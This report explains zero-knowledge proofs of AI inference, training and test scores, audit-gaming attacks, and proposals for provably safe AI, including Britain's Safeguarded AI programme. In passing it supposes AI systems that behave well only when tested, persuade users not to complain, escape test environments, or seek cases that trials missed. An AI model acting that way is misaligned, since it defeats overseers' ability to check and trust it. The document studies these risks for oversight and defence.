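Governments that agree to limit AI training would each want evidence that the others are complying. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could provide some of this evidence. If a data centre claimed to serve customers only an approved model, proofs for a sample of its answers would support the claim. Razzaq says a regulator could use such proofs to confirm that hardware is serving a model and to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

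The proofs would show that the data centre can produce answers from the approved model, but not that it does nothing else. Song points out that such a proof establishes that the provider has a correct computation, not which processor carried it out or when. A company could answer customers with a tenth of its chips and train a forbidden model on the rest, and every proof would still pass verification. Inspectors would also need to account for the data centre's total computing capacity and compare it with what the proven answers require.

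*AViD Workshop 2026* still describes provable inference as a prototype that Anthropic has committed to developing. FlashProve has since made proofs possible for a model of 400 billion parameters, but neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*). A month after FlashProve's release, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools for verifying an agreement not ready to use. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres start up again while the pause continued.

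## Can a secret model be proved accurate, fair, robust or properly trained?

Suppose the provider screens the payments assistant's emails with a secret classifier that looks for personal data. A proof of inference can show that the same classifier screened every email, but not that it is any good. An outsider who can't inspect the classifier could ask for proof of any of these statements about it:

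- It got at least 95% of a given set of test emails right.
- It gives the right answer for every input in a given region.
- It is the result of running a stated training procedure on a particular dataset.

None of these properties implies the others. A properly trained model can be useless, and a model that scores well on a test can fail on slightly different inputs.

### Passing a test that the provider has already seen

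Certifying a test score needs little new cryptography. The auditor sends the provider $n$ test emails $x_i$ with the right answers $y_i$. The provider commits to the model $h$ and proves in zero knowledge that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne y_i] \le t$$

The sum counts the wrong answers, and $t$ is the highest error rate the auditor allows. This amounts to $n$ proofs of inference plus a count.

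The weak point is that the provider sees the test before it commits to a model, so it can choose a model to suit the test. A lookup table with the right answers to 1,000 test emails would score 100% but be useless for any other email.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such an audit can mislead. In one attack, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data from the same distribution. An insurer that saves money by rejecting claims would have a motive to use such an attack. In the fairness tests, models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data, but in use their decisions depended almost entirely on sex.

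Also requiring a proof of correct training wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the provider ran the training procedure honestly on data it had designed to enable the attack. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation either. Luck and colleagues worked mostly with decision trees and prove that the attack succeeds on them. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

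Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six have no protection against the attack. The other three don't specify when the provider learns the test data, but their papers suggest using public datasets, which any provider can get in advance. Luck and colleagues don't claim to have broken the cryptography in any of the nine schemes. The proofs correctly establish a result on particular data.

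### How many fresh samples an audit needs

The repair is to reverse the order. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws $n$ fresh examples, and the provider proves the model's score on those. Since the model can no longer change, the test is independent of it and ordinary statistics applies. If $\ell$ is the model's true error rate and $\hat\ell$ is its error rate on the test, Hoeffding's inequality gives

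$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\ell - \ell| > \delta\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

The auditor passes the model if $\hat\ell \le t + \delta$. A model whose true error rate is at most $t$ will then almost always pass, and one whose true error rate is above $t + 2\delta$ will almost always fail. To keep the chance of either mistake below $\alpha$, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

For a target error rate of 5% and a 0.1% chance of a mistake, this gives:

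| Margin $\delta$ | Fresh samples | True error rate of a model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,521 | at most 15% |
| 2 points | 9,502 | at most 9% |
| 1 point | 38,005 | at most 7% |
| 0.5 points | 152,019 | at most 6% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 samples for a margin of two points and 40,000 for one point.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the email classifier, though. If only 1% of emails contain personal data, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The auditor has to test the miss rate separately, which takes 9,502 emails that contain personal data for a margin of two percentage points. A stricter test, which requires the classifier to catch every such email, needs only 342 fresh ones to show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 2%. But a classifier that misses only 1% of them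 would fail this test about 97% of the time.

Audit data also can't be reused once the provider has seen it. The auditor can collect new data every time, hide the test from the provider with further cryptography, or keep auditing the model on real customers' data while it is in service. In every case, the result applies only to emails like those in the sample so, like Ray's conformal certificates, it fails once an attacker writes the emails.

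### Bounds on a network that nobody may inspect

A proof about a region of inputs covers even those that nobody has tested. *FairProof* (2024) uses such proofs for *individual fairness*, which requires a model to treat similar people alike, for example two loan applicants who differ only in sex. The provider makes a separate certificate for each customer. The method enumerates the possible on-off patterns of the network's units, so the computation grows exponentially as the network grows, and the method can handle only models with about 100 parameters.

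*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that works on much larger networks. It uses the linear bounds described earlier. The auditor knows the network's layout, the input and the size of the region around it, but not the weights, which are needed to calculate the bounds. The provider therefore calculates them privately, commits to all the intermediate bounds, and proves that each one follows from the last.

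Checking a bound is easier than finding one. For a ReLU whose input lies between −2 and 2, the line $z/2 + 1$ is an upper bound. The proof has to check this only at −2 and 2, because the ReLU's graph bends upwards and so can't rise above a straight line between two of its own points. For smooth S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, four points are enough: the two ends of the range and the two points where the curve is parallel to the line. The range must stay hidden, because it depends on the weights.

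Zhong and colleagues report these results on a single processor core:

| Network | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof's test network | about 100 | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| Text filters | 4,000 | 20–23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digit classifier, ReLU | 2.9 million | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digit classifier, S-shaped units | 2.9 million | 327–334 s | 14 s | 31–32 MB |

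On its own test network, FairProof took about twice as long as PANDA to make a proof, but its proofs were smaller and quicker to verify. It couldn't run on the smallest digit classifier. PANDA's times are somewhat understated because the prototype leaves out the steps that make the proofs zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect these steps to increase the proving time only by a small factor. Even without these steps, proving the bounds for the ReLU digit classifier takes about 500 times as long as computing them.

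The text filters belong to the same family as the competition filters discussed earlier, so a provider could already make this kind of proof for a small email classifier. But each proof covers only the region around one input, and a provider could choose a model that is robust around the inputs it expects. To estimate how often the classifier is robust, the auditor would again have to draw fresh inputs after the provider commits to the model. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take about 2.3 days on one core. The same number of proofs for the ReLU digit classifier would take 26 days, although the work could be split across many cores.

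*FairZK* (2025) avoids test sets differently, by deriving a bound on unfairness between groups from the hidden weights and some aggregate information about the inputs. There are no test answers to memorise, but Zhong and colleagues consider the bounds weaker, and somebody has to vouch for the aggregate information.

### When rounding proves a false claim

Suppose the provider has to show that the score of a wrong answer never exceeds the score of the right one. The exact upper bound on the difference is

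$$0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 - 0.010 = 0.002$$

This is above zero, so the claim may be false. But if the proof system rounds values to the nearest hundredth, each 0.004 becomes 0, the total becomes −0.01, and the provider gets a valid proof.

*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in earlier zero-knowledge certificates. These proofs use fixed-point numbers, which lose more precision than ordinary floating-point numbers and so produce larger errors.

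Their remedy is to round outwards. Azkaban represents each value as an interval, and its operations keep the true value inside despite rounding. In the example, an upper bound must round up, so each 0.004 becomes 0.01, the total becomes 0.02, and the proof fails, as it should. But the intervals get wider with each operation, so proofs of some true claims also fail. Outward rounding is well established outside cryptography. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) mentions its use in PyRAT, one of the two tools with no known errors in the 2026 verification competition.

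Azkaban handles both simple networks and convolutional ones, the usual kind for images. Das and colleagues report that it is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol for individual fairness, presumably FairProof, and works for much larger models. According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster still and its proofs are much smaller, but it lacks Azkaban's guarantee about rounding. PANDA always rounds down when it rescales a number, which can make an upper bound too low.

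Zhong and colleagues checked for this by experiment. PANDA's bounds differed from those of the ordinary calculation by less than 0.3% on the ReLU networks with 14-bit numbers, but by 12.6% on FairProof's tiny network with 8-bit numbers. PANDA also confirmed every claim that the ordinary method had proved. But they tested only those claims, so they couldn't have found a case where PANDA proves something false.

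*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) takes a third approach and calculates how large the accumulated rounding error can get, assuming that no number overflows. An auditor could then require a safety margin larger than that error. Neither such a margin nor outward rounding in the proof accounts for rounding in the network that customers use, the problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

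### What a proof of training states

A proof of training concerns how the provider made the model. The provider commits to a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, and proves that

$$M = \text{Train}(D)$$

for a public training procedure. Any random choices count as part of $D$, since otherwise the same data could lead to many different models. If the proof is valid, the provider didn't write the model by hand, skip part of the training, or mix in other data. Combined with a proof about $D$, it could show that the model learned only from approved records.

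*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data such as credit records. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Although the trees have to be built in order, once the model is complete the prover can calculate every tree's predictions and then check the trees separately. The main check is that each branch splits the data at least as well as any alternative would have.

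An interactive proof of training covers a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the usual version's. Proving the training of 100 trees on datasets of up to about 40,000 records took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast local network. The prover and verifier exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes.

Melissaris and colleagues found a familiar flaw in earlier proofs of training and inference. A dishonest prover could let numbers wrap around in the finite field, which reverses the result of a comparison, and then pass off a poor branch as the best one. ZKBoost prevents this with range checks on the intermediate values.

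Even a flawless proof of training is weak evidence of a model's quality, because the provider still chooses the data. This is a particular problem for *differential privacy*, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. One scheme that Luck and colleagues examined proves that the training procedure added the required random noise. But the right amount of noise depends on assumptions about the dataset, and a provider can violate those assumptions while following the procedure exactly. Committing to the model before a test doesn't help, because the scheme has no test. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the details to future work.

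### From training steps to a final score

Neural networks learn in many small steps, and each step adds to the time needed to prove that the training was done properly. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes 882 seconds to prove one step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving the score of a finished language model instead of its training, although the "PoT" in their system's name, zkLLMPoT, stands for "proof of training". The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the provider proves how well the model predicts them. Luck and colleagues recommend the same order. The auditor can also choose other measures, such as the difference in score between two groups or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

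Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For 13 billion parameters it takes 131 seconds, and verification takes less than half a second. They added up the times of the main operations, which they measured separately on synthetic numbers, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof for a real trained model.

An audit also needs far more than one text. At these speeds, proving 10,000 texts for the smaller models would take five to seven days on one processor. FlashProve might be better for yes-or-no questions, because it needs to prove only one token of each answer. At its reported speed, it could prove 10,000 answers from a 400-billion-parameter model in about 26 hours, although the auditor would see each answer and not just the score.

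### Spot checks on a frontier training run

A test score can't show how much computing power went into a model or whether training included a forbidden phase. Regulators care about both, and at present they rely on what companies report. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed recording a whole training run but proving only randomly chosen parts of it:

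1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training specification, dataset and initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the company proves that it ran one complete training step on them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the *genesis proof*.
3. During training, the company's processors hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines, as independent evidence that the computation took place.
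4. The auditor picks steps and values at random. The company reruns those steps and proves that the results match the hashes and that the arithmetic is right.

The proofs would follow the processors' own floating-point rules, so the company wouldn't have to train a whole-number version of the model. But a rerun must reproduce every digit, so the company has to fix the order in which it adds numbers.

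Random checks are very good at finding widespread fraud, but they often miss rare errors. If 1% of the values in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 values has about a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing them all. If only one value in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of the same size misses them all 63% of the time.

Policy limits would work like the assistant's spending cap. If $f_t$ is the number of arithmetic operations in step $t$, the proof for that step updates a running total and checks it against a published limit:

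$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max}$$

The condition $F_t \le F_{\max}$ must hold throughout the training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. If the limit had been $10^{25}$, the threshold in the EU's AI Act for models with systemic risk, Meta would have been unable to produce valid proofs after about a quarter of the run. Training on machines outside the system wouldn't count towards the limit. Other claims could cover the type of training or the share of the data that a public classifier flags.

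Most of this doesn't exist yet:

| Part | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | Works for a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 processors, at 1.6–8.2% extra cost |
| Hashing during training | Reported extra cost of 1.6–3.3%, with a target of 0.5–1.5% |
| Circuits for floating-point arithmetic | Designed, with estimated costs |
| Device to record traffic at full network speed | Open problem |
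| Matching the traffic to values in the model | Open problem |
| Proof of the backward pass | Open problem |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total extra cost to the company of 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million training run. They think a working version could be ready in about 36 months if researchers make coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It would not cover mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, later reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between processors inside a single machine.

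They consider the riskiest open problem to be proving the *backward pass*, the part of each training step that works out how to adjust the weights. They write that nobody has proved one in zero knowledge for a network with a million parameters or more. Kaizen has done so for a network with 10 million parameters using finite-field arithmetic, so what is missing is presumably a proof for floating-point arithmetic. If such a proof turns out to be fundamentally impractical, they would have to redesign the protocol.

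## Could proofs of this kind guarantee that advanced AI is safe?

Each proof described so far concerns one stated property, such as a day's payments or the computing power used in a training run. Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI system, perhaps one more capable than any person, will not cause serious harm.

### Building only what can be proved safe

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at virtually every intellectual task. Training and testing can make bad behaviour rarer, but a clever enough adversary might find the failures that remain. A proof rules out such failures, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". For example, the payments assistant can't produce a valid proof that 510 is at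 most 500, however clever it becomes.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code from small programs to much of the world's dangerous technology. Powerful software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and processors would not run software without one. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. They call this a *provable contract*. If terrorists asked an AI to design a deadly virus, the design software would need a proof that the virus is safe for humans, and no such proof exists. The DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof too.

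Advocates of such proofs propose verifying ordinary code rather than a giant neural network. A network would learn a task, other software would convert what it had learned into code, and only the code would be deployed. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that adds. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Nobody has converted a whole language model in this way.

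Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a safety proof must have a flaw. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that the axioms allow. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow a situation that violates it. The argument holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely, because the computer has finitely many states and a long enough proof could go through them all. But failing to find a proof doesn't mean that none exists. And if the axioms describe the world only roughly, the situation that violates the property might never arise.

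### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this ambition into a general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 co-authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, needs three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
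- a *safety specification*, which states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the model.

"Safety" has its everyday meaning here, not the technical meaning of a safety property. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The researchers think testing alone is inadequate, partly because an AI system might behave well only when it detects a test.

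The world model doesn't have to be complete. For example, it can allow for everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what each one will do. The verifier then has to show that the car is safe in every case. Mitsch and colleagues' robot proof covered any walking speed up to a limit.

If the model may be wrong, the guarantee becomes weaker. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

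$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Somebody also has to justify the 0.1% figure with evidence about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, followed by models proven to agree with the laws of physics. The top level uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The proof of the spending cap comes close to this, since it holds whatever the assistant proposes and whatever the landlord does.

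### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI help run energy networks or clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

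In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

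According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA was spending £22 million by December 2026 on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of real software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Some teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are still developing languages for world models and specifications, and the programme ends in late 2027.

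ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement. It hasn't concluded that adequate world models are impossible. But without the second phase of physical applications, the most ambitious part of the framework remains largely untested.

### Proofs about symbols, harm in the world

The main objection is that a proof about symbols can't guarantee what happens in the physical world, where harm occurs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could cover every state the design allowed, but they couldn't prove what the Martian weather would be or whether a transistor would fail during the descent.

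One version of the objection is fairly weak. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. But current physics is extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers and people operate.

A more serious problem is that scientists lack detailed knowledge of cells, people and societies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest living cells. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complex.

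A model can leave out most of this detail if its errors are always on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that nobody can audit. A verifier also has to rule out every plan that would work, while an attacker needs only one.

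General-purpose agents make the modelling harder. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes them as systems that work out what to do in environments that nobody has completely modelled in advance. This ability is a large part of their appeal. To prove that such an agent is safe, its developers would have to supply the missing model or restrict the agent to environments they have already modelled.

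Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. Developers could instead use something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a chatbot optimised to minimise complaints might learn to talk people out of complaining.

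Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to define what the system should do. That is true, but a guarantee does not cover harms that the definition leaves out, which a human reviewer can still notice.

Finally, the proof has to describe the machine in use. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox. The laboratory can check the proof quickly, but it can't easily check that the chips inside match the design and contain no hidden circuit. Attackers can also exploit the physics of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, which they list as an unsolved problem. The proofs of inference described earlier can show that a particular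 model produced an answer, but they cover only computation, not a machine that handles chemicals.

### A bank transfer and a new drug

These objections apply much more strongly to an AI system that designs a safe drug than to the gate on the assistant's payments.

| What a guarantee needs | Gate on bank transfers | System that designs a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The day's payments, a clock and the proposed amount | The molecule's effects on every kind of patient, over years |
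| Specification | Each recipient's total is at most 500 | The benefits outweigh the harms |
| Verifier | A sum, and a short proof by induction | None that anyone knows how to build |
| Match with reality | Only the gate can move money | The pills contain that molecule, and patients take them as directed |

The gate works well because it guarantees only a narrow property, such as that a payment is within the cap. A payment of 490 to a fraudster posing as the landlord would still meet that condition. To guarantee that the assistant never causes its user a financial loss, the gate would need a model of who is honest, and the objections to broader safety guarantees would then apply to it too.

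For the drug, software can prove narrower statements, such as that the molecule isn't on a list of banned substances or that a toxicity predictor gives it a low score. But selecting molecules with low scores also selects toxic ones that the predictor scored wrongly. Suppose an AI screens a million molecules, of which 1,000 are safe, and the predictor clears all the safe ones and 1% of the toxic ones. It clears 10,990 molecules in total, and 91% of them are toxic.

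Engineers allow for errors in their model of a bridge by building the bridge stronger than the model requires. Such a margin is much harder to leave in chemistry, because small changes to a molecule can have large effects. Methanol differs from the alcohol in drinks by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet a small glass of it can blind or kill.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug regulation, which requires companies to prove to officials that their products are safe. But drug companies do this with clinical trials, because nobody can derive a drug's effects from its chemistry. If a side effect never occurs in a trial of 3,000 patients, the trial shows only that the effect probably occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000. The comparison is a good argument for demanding strong evidence before release, but it doesn't show that the evidence can be a mathematical proof.

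### What cheap proofs change

The amount of work required used to be one of the main objections to formal verification. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person per year.

AI has changed this quickly. In 2024, as Ammann recounts, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing formal proofs in Lean.

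AI is also writing verified software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82%, 44% or 27% of the tasks, depending on the proof language. In 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

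$$\forall x:\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x$$

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the hard steps were generating the code and its proof, and that AI would probably soon take over both. They have largely been right, so the objection that proofs take too many years of expert work is no longer enough reason to dismiss their plan.

But in all these examples, somebody had already decided what to prove. AlphaProof's problems came from the olympiad, and the benchmark included a specification for each task. Even the zlib theorem doesn't require files to be compressed, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. Ammann writes in the revised plan that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as the search for proofs speeds up.

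AI can also suggest specifications, criticise them and look for cases on which two versions differ, such as two payments made on either side of midnight, but people still have to choose between the versions. World models will probably improve more slowly than proofs, because they depend on experiments as well as reasoning, and some experiments take years, such as those that test a drug's long-term effects.

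### Guarantees for the parts

A middle position is to prove what can be proved about software, interfaces and protocols, without promising that the whole system is safe. The British programme now takes roughly this position. Ammann argues that fixing bugs one at a time favours attackers, who can exploit a flaw before the fix is installed. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break, including software for a crewed helicopter.

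Investors have also put 70 million dollars into &Truth, a company that Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, co-founded to prove code safe, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

Such guarantees matter for AI safety as well as ordinary security. Verified software could make it harder for an AI agent to escape from its test environment, or for a thief to steal a model's weights. But it doesn't control how an agent uses the access it has. A verified firewall could ensure that only authorised operators reach a water plant's controls, but if one of those operators is an AI agent, the firewall won't stop it from opening the wrong valve.

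### Where the sides differ

Supporters and sceptics agree more than their slogans suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is relative to a model and a specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the larger ambition, broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

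Researchers disagree about whether narrow guarantees can add up to a general one. Tegmark and Omohundro would guard the devices through which an AI could do the most damage, so that nobody has to predict everything it might attempt. This is most convincing where a simple rule is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of those pathogens and an exact way to compare sequences with it. Blocking a virus that nobody has seen before requires a much stronger rule, that every design be provably safe for humans, which again requires a model of the human body. An AI that does harm by persuading people may not need a dangerous device.

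They also disagree about whether the world would accept the restriction. Hatfield-Dodds argues that replacing generally capable AI with verified software would be uncompetitive. Tegmark proposes making AGI without quantitative safety bounds illegal, like a drug without them. That would require governments to act together, and Ammann now considers timely agreement on the gatekeeper version less likely.

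The remaining dispute is over what evidence to accept when there is no proof. Regulators approve drugs on the basis of trials and accept some remaining risk. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this standard too weak for AGI, because a hostile system could seek out the cases that the trials missed. Their concern is reasonable, but no proof is available today, so the choice for the drug designer is between relying on weaker evidence and not using the system.
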